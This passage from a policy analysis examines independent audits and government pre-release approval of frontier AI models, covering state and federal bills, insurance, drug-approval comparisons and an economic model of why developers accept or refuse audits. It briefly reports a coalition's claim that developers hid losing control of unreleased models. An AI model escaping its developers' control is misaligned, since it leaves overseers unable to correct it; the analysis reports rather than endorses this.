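According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), the bill would also let a state emergency office order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release. A companion bill, SB 27, would require developers to publish monthly figures on how they divide their computing power, subject to independent verification. Verifying those figures would take much the same skill that auditors would need to detect secret training runs at AAL-3.

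Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a commentary on the two bills, strongly supports AB 1 but expects its technical problems to be fixed. He reports that the bill would lower the threshold for a frontier model to 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the current figure. The federal draft that would license IVOs nationally would also override, for three years, state laws on AI model development, and Newsweek notes that it could conflict with some of California's proposals.

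### Rewarding audits instead of requiring them

Some supporters of independent oversight would rather make audits attractive than compulsory. Their approach borrows from "regulatory markets", an idea that Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, proposed for AI with Jack Clark in 2019. In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Each company must hire one of these regulators, which compete to find cheaper and better methods. Unlike an auditor, the private regulator also writes the detailed rules.

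Hadfield and Clark's proposal would require companies to have a regulator but let them choose which one. SB 813 began in 2025 as a voluntary version of the same idea. California's attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. Each would have presented a plan for controlling risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, then certified models that met its requirements. The bill offered companies legal protection as an incentive to participate.

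That protection shrank as the bill moved through the legislature. Suppose a hospital uses a certified model to check drug doses, and a patient injured by a bad recommendation sues the developer.

| Version of SB 813 | What certification or an audit would do for the developer |
|---|---|
| First 2025 version | Give it a defense to liability, because the model had a certificate at the time of the injury |
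| Later 2025 version | Make the court presume that it took reasonable care, unless the patient proved otherwise |
| Signed law, 2026 | Give the court relevant evidence, which does not settle the case |

Under the first version, developers would have valued the certificate for the protection it gave them in court, however carefully the certifier had worked. Certifiers would then have had a reason to compete on price and leniency, to the detriment of patients, who had no say in choosing the certifier.

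The attorney general could have refused to renew a lax certifier but would have struggled to identify one. Catastrophes are rare, so a careless certifier and a strict one could have identical records for years. Regulatory markets have the same problem when the government judges private regulators by rare outcomes.

Brundage and colleagues take no firm position on legal shields for developers, but they warn that a broad shield in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. They find the argument for a shield strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that even the best safeguards could not plausibly have prevented, which is very different from the patient's case.

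Insurance could reward audits without taking away anyone's right to sue. Insurers know little about the risks of frontier AI, and some have begun to exclude it from their policies. Audits would give them information they could use to set prices. They could then offer cheaper cover to an audited developer, or to a hospital that uses an audited model. The company AIUC has proposed an underwriting standard along these lines. Insurers also have a better reason than developers to want honest audits, because insurers pay when something goes wrong.

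A 10% discount on insurance premiums, however, would cover a yearly AAL-1 audit only if the developer was paying at least $3 million to $6 million a year in premiums. The largest risks are also the hardest to insure. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work mostly for ordinary losses from using AI, and less well for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. The strongest audits would matter most for these development risks.

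### Where the plan is weakest

Independence rules make the shortage of auditors worse than a head count would show, because many of the best-qualified people own shares in frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with a direct stake in the audited company from leading its audit, but would let them help if they disclose the stake.

Limiting an auditor's reliance on any one client is also difficult because only a small number of companies train frontier models. Some professions start to worry when a single client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor would need at least ten equal clients to stay within a 10% limit, or seven to stay within 15%. The paper suggests that auditors might need to find other work or have a looser limit.

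Supervising auditors also costs money. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that the July 2025 version of AB 1405 would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to an August 2025 analysis by the California Senate Committee on Appropriations. If 50 auditors registered and fees covered the whole amount, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that, but a small nonprofit might not. Fees on that scale would push out the new auditors the plan needs, though the signed law differs from the July version and the state could subsidize the registry.

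Brundage and colleagues would expand auditing capacity by training academics, accrediting specialists and letting several organizations share one audit. They also want regular public counts of how many good audits the profession can carry out, so that legislators don't demand more. This is sensible, and it implies that any audit requirement should start with a few of the largest developers.

The lack of an agreed standard is harder to remedy, and the paper acknowledges that no sufficiently detailed criteria exist. AB 1405 tells auditors to follow recognized industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", but few are available for frontier safety. Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals of an audit constant and let the methods change with the technology. An overseer could then punish an auditor who skipped tests or ignored evidence, but it could not tell the auditor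 how much risk is acceptable, which is a political decision.

*Assessing AI* (2025), from the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, argues that no single scope of inquiry or degree of independence suits every purpose. Effective assessment therefore depends on deciding what the result is for, then choosing the scope and assessor to match. The hospital needs a narrow, repeatable comparison of applicants before it signs a contract, while someone looking for unknown dangers in a frontier model needs a wide brief and independence from the developer. A single state label such as "IVO" could hide that difference from customers.

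The last problem is that auditors compete for clients. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls of relying on evaluators. Competition for clients is an old pitfall in other industries, and banning fees that depend on an audit's results doesn't remove it. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, public disclosure of financial ties and, eventually, payment by someone other than the audited company. They wanted progress on new ways to pay auditors by the end of 2026. California's two laws, signed in September 2026, both let the audited company pay.

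## The case for government approval before release

Under the state laws passed so far, a developer can release a frontier model even if an auditor finds it dangerous. Some supporters of outside checks see this as the main flaw in those laws. They argue that an audit protects the public only if a public authority decides what is safe enough and can block a model's release.

Suppose an auditor finds that a frontier developer's new model can break into a hospital's computers unaided. Under an audit requirement like Illinois's, the developer has met its obligation by submitting to the audit. It can start selling the model the next day unless its own published policy forbids the release.

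### The September coalition letter

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that senators negotiating a federal AI bill in September 2026 wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

Two days later, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer. The signatories included several AI safety groups, but also Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which also signed, published the letter. The signatories argued that the summer's incidents with AI agents and several whistleblower accounts had shown that advanced AI poses catastrophic risks. They said developers had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and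 that the companies' voluntary commitments to transparency "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

The coalition therefore wanted the government, "not AI companies", to set binding safety standards. It also asked for mandatory independent audits, for more examination of models before developers use them internally or release them, and for states to stay free to pass stricter laws.

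Government standards would stop developers from passing audits by writing themselves easy policies. The letter does not ask for a licensing system or say who should be able to stop a release. But a developer can treat a fine as a business expense if the release earns more than the fine. People who accept the coalition's argument therefore have good reason to also want the government to be able to refuse a release.

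### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

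| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two House Democrats and one Republican | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
| Who tests | IVOs | Government evaluators inside the company | IVOs |
| Against what standard | Evaluations that the new regulator sets up | Safety standards that the government sets | No binding federal safety standard |
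| Who can block a model | The government, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary | The government |
| What a vendor faces for refusing | No approval, so no lawful release | Civil penalties and a possible block | A possible block; the July version added daily fines |

Of the three, Hashim and colleagues describe only **the MONITOR Act** as a full licensing system. Schiff introduced it on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he had already praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and called for a law requiring them.

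If a model needs government approval, it stays off the market until officials grant it. This differs from giving officials only the power to block a release, because then the model goes out unless they act in time.

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. The bill would have required developers to submit their most powerful models to an Energy Department testing program before release, or pay at least $1 million a day.

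**The SAFE AI Act** would give the government the largest role. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use as well as before release, much as California's ASSURE Act proposes. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

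The sponsors set out their plans in November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs promised civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, said companies should show they have "done their homework" before their systems are widely used.

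The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only 18 months after passage, or in September 2028 if Congress passed it in March 2027. Until then, the secretary could halt models but would have no evaluators inside the companies to identify which ones to halt.

**The FRONTIER Act** began as a bipartisan bill by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. The original went to House committees on July 23 and was still pending there in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version.

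Supporters of California's SB 813 doubt that fixed rules can work. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, the group behind the bill, said in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". He wants competing verifiers who are held accountable for real-world outcomes.

The July version would have licensed private auditors, given the regulator 180 days to write the main rules, and fined companies up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A developer that refused an audit for a month could have owed $30 million, far more than Illinois's $1 million for a first violation. But even a company at Illinois's revenue threshold of $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day, more than the daily fine for one violation. The largest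 developers take in much more, so for them the power to block a release matters more than the fine.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting the coalition's criteria because it combines government standards, compulsory outside testing and freedom for states to go further. The FRONTIER Act falls short on standards, because its regulator could stop a dangerous model but would have no binding federal rule to cite if the developer disputed the danger.

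### The federal review of new models

The US government already reviews some models before release. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that before the announcement, the Trump administration had dismissed national security worries about AI and had mostly tried to override state safety laws. Its position changed markedly after the announcement.

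In early June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, Roll Call (2026) reported. Obernolte and Trahan's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) said that the order called on developers to submit models for a 30-day review. PYMNTS reported that the administration planned to have several agencies test models for cybersecurity and national security risks, and defended this testing as voluntary. IAPP's *A view from DC* described the order as a pivot toward oversight, "at least when it comes to their national security implications". The review is therefore narrower than an audit of a whole company, and a model that made users emotionally dependent could presumably pass it.

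A developer can formally decline to take part, but in practice the review seems to work much like approval. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act, which would prohibit releasing any advanced model without permission, would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

In August, senators asked the administration to explain its "current policy and approach to limiting access to advanced AI models". Their questions covered restrictions on development, release, exports, customers and access by foreign nationals (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). In October, the White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026). The task force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

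A developer with overseas customers or foreign researchers has good reason to accept the review even if it is officially optional, because the government could make its business difficult in other ways.

Supporters of government approval see this arrangement as having some of the force of mandatory approval without the safeguards. The senators asked what public process and standards the administration uses to decide that a model is too risky, which suggests that it had not published clear ones. A president can also revoke an executive order at any time.

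### Drug approval as a model

The usual comparison is with medicines. In 1937, a liquid antibacterial drug killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required drug makers to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. But a company could start selling the drug if the agency raised no objection within about two months. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad, Congress instead required companies to get FDA approval before selling a new drug, and to prove that it worked.

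A drug maker first tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals. The company needs the FDA's clearance before testing the compound on people, usually in three phases that begin with a few dozen volunteers and end with hundreds or thousands of patients. It pays for the trials and often hires contractors to run them. FDA staff then examine the data, inspect some of the trial sites and decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

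This shows that a government can control release without doing all the testing. The MONITOR Act would similarly have private organizations do the tests. The early clearance for human trials resembles the SAFE AI Act's testing before internal use, since both apply while the product is still experimental.

The comparison with drug approval is weakest after release. An approved pill contains the same compound years later, but developers keep changing their models. If a developer ships an update every two weeks and each review takes 30 days, at least two reviews will always be under way. If officials review only the first version, their approval will soon apply to a model that is no longer in use.

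The July FRONTIER Act required the regulator to define a "substantial modification", and the EU's AI Act relies on a similar concept. The definition will be hard to write because a little extra training can remove a model's refusals, while a large update might add nothing dangerous.

The FDA faces the same problem with medical devices that contain AI. Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers get advance approval for a plan that describes the changes they expect to make and how they will test them. That approach could suit the hiring tool, whose vendor knows roughly what next year's version will do. It suits frontier models less well, because developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it.

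Drug trials also have a defined question, such as whether patients on the drug have fewer heart attacks. A general-purpose model has many possible uses, so passing one set of tests gives little evidence about how it will behave in uses nobody thought to test.

The case for requiring approval before release is in one respect stronger for AI than for drugs. A developer that publishes its model weights can't recall them the way a drug company can recall a bad batch, so checking the model before release may be the only chance to prevent harm.

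### Whether officials have the staff and skill

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis of a blueprint for federal rules, warns that a release gate would bind only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. If CAISI were understaffed, models that needed approval, as under the MONITOR Act, would wait in a queue. Under the FRONTIER Act, some models would probably be released before anyone in government had looked at the results.

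Legislators can easily neglect this part. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique of the July bill, found that a single line in the definitions created the office. That office would have had to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, license and supervise IVOs, handle their reports and decide what counts as a substantial modification.

The government would have few companies to examine. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a private industry built from scratch. If each lab released four major models a year and each review took 30 days, CAISI would average fewer than two reviews at a time. That seems manageable, provided CAISI didn't also have to review every update.

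An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, gives another reason to license private verifiers instead of just funding CAISI: "the tests don't exist yet". Several competing organizations might well invent better tests than one agency would. But private verifiers would also lack good tests in the meantime, and the government would still have to decide which results should stop a release.

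### Whether politics would decide

The president can fire a Commerce Secretary at any time, so a secretary with the power to block models could delay one from a developer that had criticized the president, or approve one from a political ally with little scrutiny. The July FRONTIER Act would also have let the secretary appoint the official who wrote the rules and licensed the auditors.

Congress could limit the risk by requiring written standards, published reasons and a quick appeal to a court. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise "due process" and would confine the emergency power to serious and immediate dangers. According to the Washington Examiner piece, the Obernolte–Trahan bill was more cautious and allowed a state or federal attorney general to ask a court to block a product that a verifier found too dangerous to release. A president has less influence over a judge than over a secretary,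 but a court case takes time and the judge would have to weigh highly technical evidence.

Political abuse is a real risk, and a reason to replace the current review with a law. Without a published standard, a developer that suspects unfair treatment today would struggle to prove it. A law would not solve this problem if it let officials block "dangerous" models without defining the word.

### Delay and foreign rivals

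Drug makers can tolerate a review of about ten months because patents protect them for years. A frontier developer's lead over its rivals may last only a few months, so even a 30-day wait could use up much of it. American law can make foreign labs wait too, but only before they sell in the United States.

The senators who wrote to the administration in August replied that clear standards would "strengthen, not weaken, national security". They argued that companies and customers need to know the rules to keep building and using American models. A fixed 30-day review is easier to plan around than an open-ended one, since a developer can submit its model while it finishes the product and the marketing.

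The reply works less well for rules on what a company does internally. Requiring tests before internal use, or limiting how fast abilities may grow, would slow the research itself. Supporters of the SAFE AI Act want the government to have that power because they think development is moving too fast to control. Anyone who fears losing the race more than what the models might do will see that delay as a serious drawback.

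Security also protects a lead, however. A rival that steals a model's weights catches up at once, and a reviewer could refuse approval until the developer had secured them. The July FRONTIER Act already counted theft of model weights as a critical safety incident.

### Whether licensing protects incumbents

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan regulatory capture, which means an industry bending regulation to its own benefit.

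The suspicion has some basis. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models, and large companies in many industries have welcomed rules that smaller rivals could not afford.

For a company that can afford to train a frontier model, waiting for approval is a bigger barrier than the price of an audit. An established developer can keep selling last year's approved model during a review, while a newcomer with a single product earns nothing. A firm deadline for reviews would therefore help newcomers more than lower audit fees.

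A regulator can also be captured through its need for expertise. Most people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them, so the regulator will need their advice. Its standards may then come to resemble those companies' existing practices. Rules on conflicts of interest can reduce this problem, but they can't create experts who have never worked in the industry.

The companies' choices, however, don't fit the argument that they want licensing in order to shut out rivals. OpenAI has supported the FRONTIER Act, the least prescriptive of the three bills, and Anthropic circulated a draft that Hashim (2026) judged much weaker still in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. A company trying to shut out rivals would do better to back the MONITOR Act. Regulatory capture may be more likely to come through a lenient federal law that reduces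 the pressure on Congress to pass a stricter one. The 20 organizations behind the September letter, none of which sells a frontier model, asked for binding government standards.

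## What a vendor gains and loses by being audited

A vendor with a good product may want an audit, since a clean report would set it apart from careless competitors. In 1981, two economists showed that under some conditions this motive is enough to make almost every seller reveal its quality without a law. The AI market does not meet several of those conditions, which helps explain why vendors resist audits and what a rule would have to change.

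### Why silence should look bad

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with boxes of apples. Suppose buyers can see that a box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows the exact number and can be vague about it but can't get away with lying. If the seller says the box has at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it has exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by giving the true number, even as a monopolist who will never see the customer again.

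Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for "persuasion games," in which a salesman or a regulated company chooses which facts to show a customer or regulator. The customer does best to treat anything withheld with "extreme skepticism," so the salesman does best to withhold nothing.

If audits of hiring tools were free and always accurate, a law requiring them would be pointless, because almost every vendor would choose to be audited. Suppose quality ranges from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and hospitals pay what they expect a tool to be worth. If no vendor had an audit, hospitals would pay the average, 0.5, so every vendor above 0.5 would get an audit to earn more. The remaining tools would then average 0.25, so vendors between 0.25 and 0.5 would get audits too. This would continue until only the very worst vendor had nothing to gain from an audit.

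Grossman's argument depends on outsiders being able to check claims with almost no effort or expense. A doctor can prove which medical school she attended, but not that she is the best ulcer doctor in the world, because nobody has defined "best". The claim "our model is safe" is much closer to the second, since there is no agreed test for it.

### What changes when an audit costs money

Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching slides, shows how even a modest cost breaks the chain. Suppose an audit costs *c*, measured on the same scale as quality. A vendor of quality *x* that gets an audit keeps *x* − *c*. If every vendor below some threshold *T* goes without, the quality of the unaudited tools runs evenly from 0 to *T*, so hospitals pay *T*/2 for them. A vendor exactly at the threshold earns the same either way:

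*T* − *c* = *T*/2, which gives *T* = 2*c*

When an audit costs *c* = 0.2, vendors with quality below 0.4 decline it, and hospitals pay them 0.2. A vendor with quality 0.35 could prove its quality, but it would keep only 0.15 after paying the auditor. A vendor with quality 0.6 would keep 0.4, so it accepts the audit. Halving the cost of an audit would halve the share of vendors that decline, from 40% to 20%. Once the cost reaches 0.5, no vendor gains from an audit.

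Silence now tells buyers much less. A hospital pays 0.2 for a decent tool worth 0.38 and also for a terrible one worth 0.02.

Audits also leave vendors as a group worse off in this example. Hospitals pay 0.5 on average with or without audits, because the better vendors' gains equal the worse vendors' losses. But with audits, 60% of vendors spend 0.2 each on auditors, which cuts the industry's average earnings from 0.5 to 0.38. Smith notes that a company in this position would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. A trade association might therefore have a reason to oppose even a voluntary audit scheme. BSA opposed one such scheme, SB 813, though it gave a different reason.

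In *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982), one of the first papers to include such a cost, Jovanovic concluded that free markets produce too much disclosure and found no support for making it mandatory. He warned that the result seemed to depend on special features of his model, especially the assumption that sellers can't misrepresent their products. An AI vendor can make a favorable self-declaration that few customers can check. The hiring-tool arithmetic also counts only what vendors and hospitals gain and lose. A nurse rejected by a biased tool has no part in the sale, so her loss doesn't affect what an audit is worth to the vendor.

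### When buyers can't read the silence

Milgrom's result requires buyers to notice when a seller is withholding information. Under California's AB 1405, auditors report to the company they audit, so a vendor can keep a bad report private, and buyers can't tell that vendor from one that never hired an auditor.

Smith's slides cover this case too, using Ronald Dye's 1985 model. Suppose half of all vendors have an audit result they could publish for free, and the other half have none. Vendors with no result are worth 0.5 on average, which raises the price buyers will pay for a tool with no published result. Vendors with a result below about 0.41 then do better by withholding it, because buyers can't distinguish them from vendors that have none. Illinois removes this option for large frontier developers by requiring them to publish a summary and a redacted report.

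Real buyers are also less suspicious than the theory assumes. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game in which one player could share information with another or withhold it. The informed players revealed good news and hid bad news. Many of the others were not suspicious enough when information was withheld, unless they received repeated feedback. A hospital that buys a hiring tool once every few years gets little feedback, and it never finds out how the nurses it rejected would have performed.

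A third explanation comes from *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006), which starts from the puzzle of why sellers oppose disclosure laws. Used-car dealers lobbied against federal inspection and disclosure rules in 1976, restaurants opposed hygiene grades in Los Angeles in 1998, and hospitals opposed mandatory reporting of serious medical errors in 2000. Good sellers would have no reason to fight such laws if silence already exposed bad ones. The restaurant grades also changed where people ate, so diners evidently hadn't been assuming the worst about restaurants that posted nothing.

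Hotz and Xiao show that a good seller may prefer not to disclose its quality, even when disclosure is free, because disclosure can intensify price competition. Suppose a hospital sticks with a familiar hiring tool because it isn't sure the alternative is good. If both tools pass an audit, the hospital can safely switch, so it asks both vendors for a discount, and both make less money. The result depends on what customers want, and in other markets good sellers would still gain by disclosing.

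### A simple model of the decision

The vendor's choice comes down to a few quantities:

- *q* is the chance that the audit produces a bad finding.
- *G* is what the vendor gains from a pass.
- *K* is the cost of the audit, including delay.
- *H* is the harm that a bad finding does to the vendor.
- *S* is the cost of being seen to refuse.

A vendor accepts a voluntary audit if

(1 − *q*)*G* − *K* − *qH* > −*S*

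The left side is the vendor's expected payoff from the audit, and the right side is its expected payoff from refusing. Suppose a frontier developer has *G* = 10, *K* = 15, *q* = 0.3, *H* = 40 and *S* = 0, using invented figures in millions of dollars. The developer has a 70% chance of gaining 10, which is worth 7. It pays 15 for certain, and a 30% chance of losing 40 costs it another 12. The audit leaves it $20 million worse off on average, so it refuses.

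Even a developer certain to pass would refuse here, since it would lose 15 to gain 10. Refusing an audit is therefore weak evidence that a developer has something to hide.

### What lies behind the numbers

**The gain from a pass** comes mainly from customers. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help vendors win contracts, particularly with governments and regulated industries, and to save customers from investigating each model themselves. A pass can also help in court, because it is evidence, recorded before any accident, that the vendor took reasonable care. Insurers might charge an audited vendor less. But customers who already trust a vendor's safety claims won't pay extra for an audit, so *G* is small for a vendor that most people believe.

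The main cost of an audit may be delay. In a hypothetical case, a $1 million audit could delay a release by two weeks, and the developer could lose $14 million in sales to a rival that launched first. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on developers' safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to meet deadlines. Managers who apply this pressure are unlikely to welcome outside auditors, whose schedule they don't control.

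A yearly audit that isn't tied to a release, like the one in Illinois, should cause less delay. If that reduced *K* from 15 to 1, the developer's expected loss would fall from 20 to 6. The developer would still refuse a voluntary audit, but a much smaller penalty would be enough to make it agree to one.

The risk of a leak also belongs in *K*, because it exists whatever the auditor finds. A 1% chance of losing secrets worth $500 million would add $5 million to *K*. Deeper audits expose more, so this part of the cost rises with the assurance level. To reduce it, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, or giving auditors AI-written summaries instead.

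**The harm from a bad finding** is largely legal. Cooley warns that findings may become evidence in lawsuits and investigations, and that reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing gaps between a company's policies and what it does. In Illinois, the developer must give the report, within 30 days of receiving it, to the attorney general, who can sue over such gaps. Cooley advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court. A company that never hires an auditor creates no such report.

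Bad findings can also help a developer by revealing a flaw before it causes an expensive accident, so *H* should be lower. If the developer is heading toward a disaster, *H* could even be negative, because avoiding the disaster would save more money than the findings cost. But managers may not know about the disaster, while they can easily picture the lawsuit.

This creates a trade-off for legislators. Publishing audit reports makes a pass more valuable and stops vendors from hiding a failure, but it also raises *H*, which gives vendors another reason to refuse an audit or look for a lenient auditor.

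**The cost of refusing** depends on what other vendors do. Brundage and colleagues point to Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organization, as evidence that companies will pay for certification if people avoid products without it. As long as few AI vendors have audits, a refusal looks normal and *S* stays near zero. If most vendors had a certificate, customers would ask the rest why they didn't. Audits could therefore spread slowly for years and then speed up as more vendors get them.

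Governments could raise *S* without requiring audits. Brundage and colleagues want public buyers to insist that frontier developers carry explicit insurance for AI risks. If insurers then asked for an audit before offering cover, a developer that refused one might lose its government customers.

### How a penalty changes the choice

A fine adds to the cost of refusing an audit. The expected fine is the amount multiplied by the chance that the vendor will have to pay it, and the developer in the example accepts an audit once this exceeds $20 million. If the state collects a $30 million fine only half the time, the expected fine is $15 million, so the developer still refuses. Illinois's maximum of $1 million for a first violation would make almost no difference on these figures.

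Refusing an audit can cost a developer far more when it means losing a market. Suppose a state bars unaudited models, and the developer makes $30 million in profit from sales there. If an audit costs $20 million, the developer will accept it.

A rule that requires developers to pass an audit before release, not just undergo one, is harder for them to accept, because a bad finding also shuts them out of the market. The developer's expected result from the audit is now 7 − 15 − 0.3 × (40 + 30), a loss of $29 million, which is barely better than the $30 million it would lose by refusing. If the market were worth less than about $28.6 million, the developer would leave it. In practice, a developer that failed could usually fix the problem and try again, so it might lose a few months of sales rather than the whole market.

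### What a lenient auditor is worth

Now suppose the developer can choose its auditor, and a lenient one would report a bad finding only 5% of the time for the same model. With *q* = 0.05, the audit is worth 9.5 − 15 − 2 = −7.5, a loss of $7.5 million instead of $20 million. Leniency is therefore worth $12.5 million to the developer, many times the price of the audit.

| Rule (invented figures, $ millions) | Honest audit | Lenient audit | Refusal | Best choice |
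|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −20 | −7.5 | 0 | Refuse |
| Expected fine of 10 | −20 | −7.5 | −10 | Lenient audit |
| Expected fine of 25 | −20 | −7.5 | −25 | Lenient audit |
| Pass required to enter a market worth 30 | −29 | −9 | −30 | Lenient audit |

An expected fine of 10 is enough to make the developer hire a lenient auditor, but not an honest one. Every company could comply with such a law while the public learned very little. Raising the fine to 25 makes an honest audit better for the developer than refusing, but a lenient audit is still better than either. When the law requires a pass, the value of leniency to the developer rises from 12.5 to 20. Stronger penalties for refusing should therefore come with stronger controls on who picks the auditor.

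Lenient auditors also remove the developer's reason to improve the product. Suppose the developer could spend $5 million on repairs that would cut an honest auditor's chance of finding a serious problem from 30% to 5%. It would make the repairs, because its total loss would fall from $20 million to $12.5 million. But if a lenient auditor is available, the developer can get the same 5% chance without fixing anything.

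Customers can reduce a developer's incentive to choose a lenient auditor by ignoring that auditor's certificates, but they would have to know which auditors were lenient. If a lenient pass brought in no business, *G* would be zero and the lenient audit would cost the developer 17, only 3 less than an honest one. The developer would still have some reason to prefer leniency, because it would avoid the legal harm of a bad finding.

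A vendor can also get a good result by choosing an easy test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) found that when sellers choose what information to produce, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market. It also found that raising the standard for a certificate could make the market more informative and reduce spending on tests. This supports letting a public body set the pass mark, even if private auditors do the testing.

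There is still a case for letting vendors pay for audits. Stahl and Strausz (2017) argue that a market becomes more transparent when sellers buy certification than when buyers do, partly because a missing certificate then makes buyers suspicious. That advantage would shrink or disappear if paying for the certificate also got the seller a more favorable result. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, treat whether to require disclosure separately from whether certifiers report accurately. Legislators need to do the same, since experiments on auditors' incentives show that how auditors are chosen and paid can affect what they report.

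### Which vendors come out ahead

Careful vendors with cautious customers have the most to gain. If passing would bring the developer $30 million in extra profit from banks and hospitals, and an honest auditor had only a 5% chance of finding a serious problem, the expected extra profit would be $28.5 million. Subtracting $15 million for the audit and $2 million in expected losses from a bad finding leaves a gain of $11.5 million, so the developer would volunteer. With the original 30% chance of a bad finding, it would expect to lose $6 million and would still refuse.

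Careful vendors may also want audits to be compulsory for everyone. Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some companies take part, the responsible ones bear the costs while the public remains exposed to the weakest developers. A serious accident at one company can also damage its competitors, as Three Mile Island did in the nuclear industry, so each vendor has an interest in having the others checked. Aviation industry leaders supported federal safety rules in 1926 because they believed airplanes wouldn't reach their full commercial potential without such rules.

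Large incumbents also have a less admirable reason to want the same law, which is that it would burden smaller rivals. Financial auditing gives some idea of the size of that burden. In *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, examined a sample of 96 listed companies. Total audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company grew large enough to need an outside auditor's opinion on its financial controls. The sample was too small to represent all listed companies. But two studies GAO reviewed found that smaller companies spent more on compliance as a share of their assets, and one of them traced this to fixed costs. Larger companies could also afford better internal systems, which reduced their auditors' work.

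A $219,000 bill would be about 11% of revenue for a hiring-tool vendor with $2 million in annual sales, but only 0.1% for one with $200 million. The larger vendor could lose money on the audit and still profit from the law if enough small rivals left the market. For the frontier developer, a $20 million audit becomes worthwhile if the rule requiring it also brings in $25 million of business from competitors that can't comply. The developer could then refuse every voluntary audit and lobby for a compulsory one without contradicting itself.

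Vendors can support an audit mandate for different reasons, and the exemptions they ask for help show which. A vendor that wants to burden small rivals should oppose exempting them, while one that mainly fears reckless competitors of its own size can accept a high threshold. Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold exempts most of an incumbent's small rivals.

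## How AI companies have acted when audits were proposed

Praising audits in public commits a company to little, so its response to particular bills is better evidence of what it wants. Since 2024, lawmakers have given AI companies many chances to support or oppose an audit rule. The White House has also persuaded six of them to promise audits without a rule requiring them.

### California's disappearing audits

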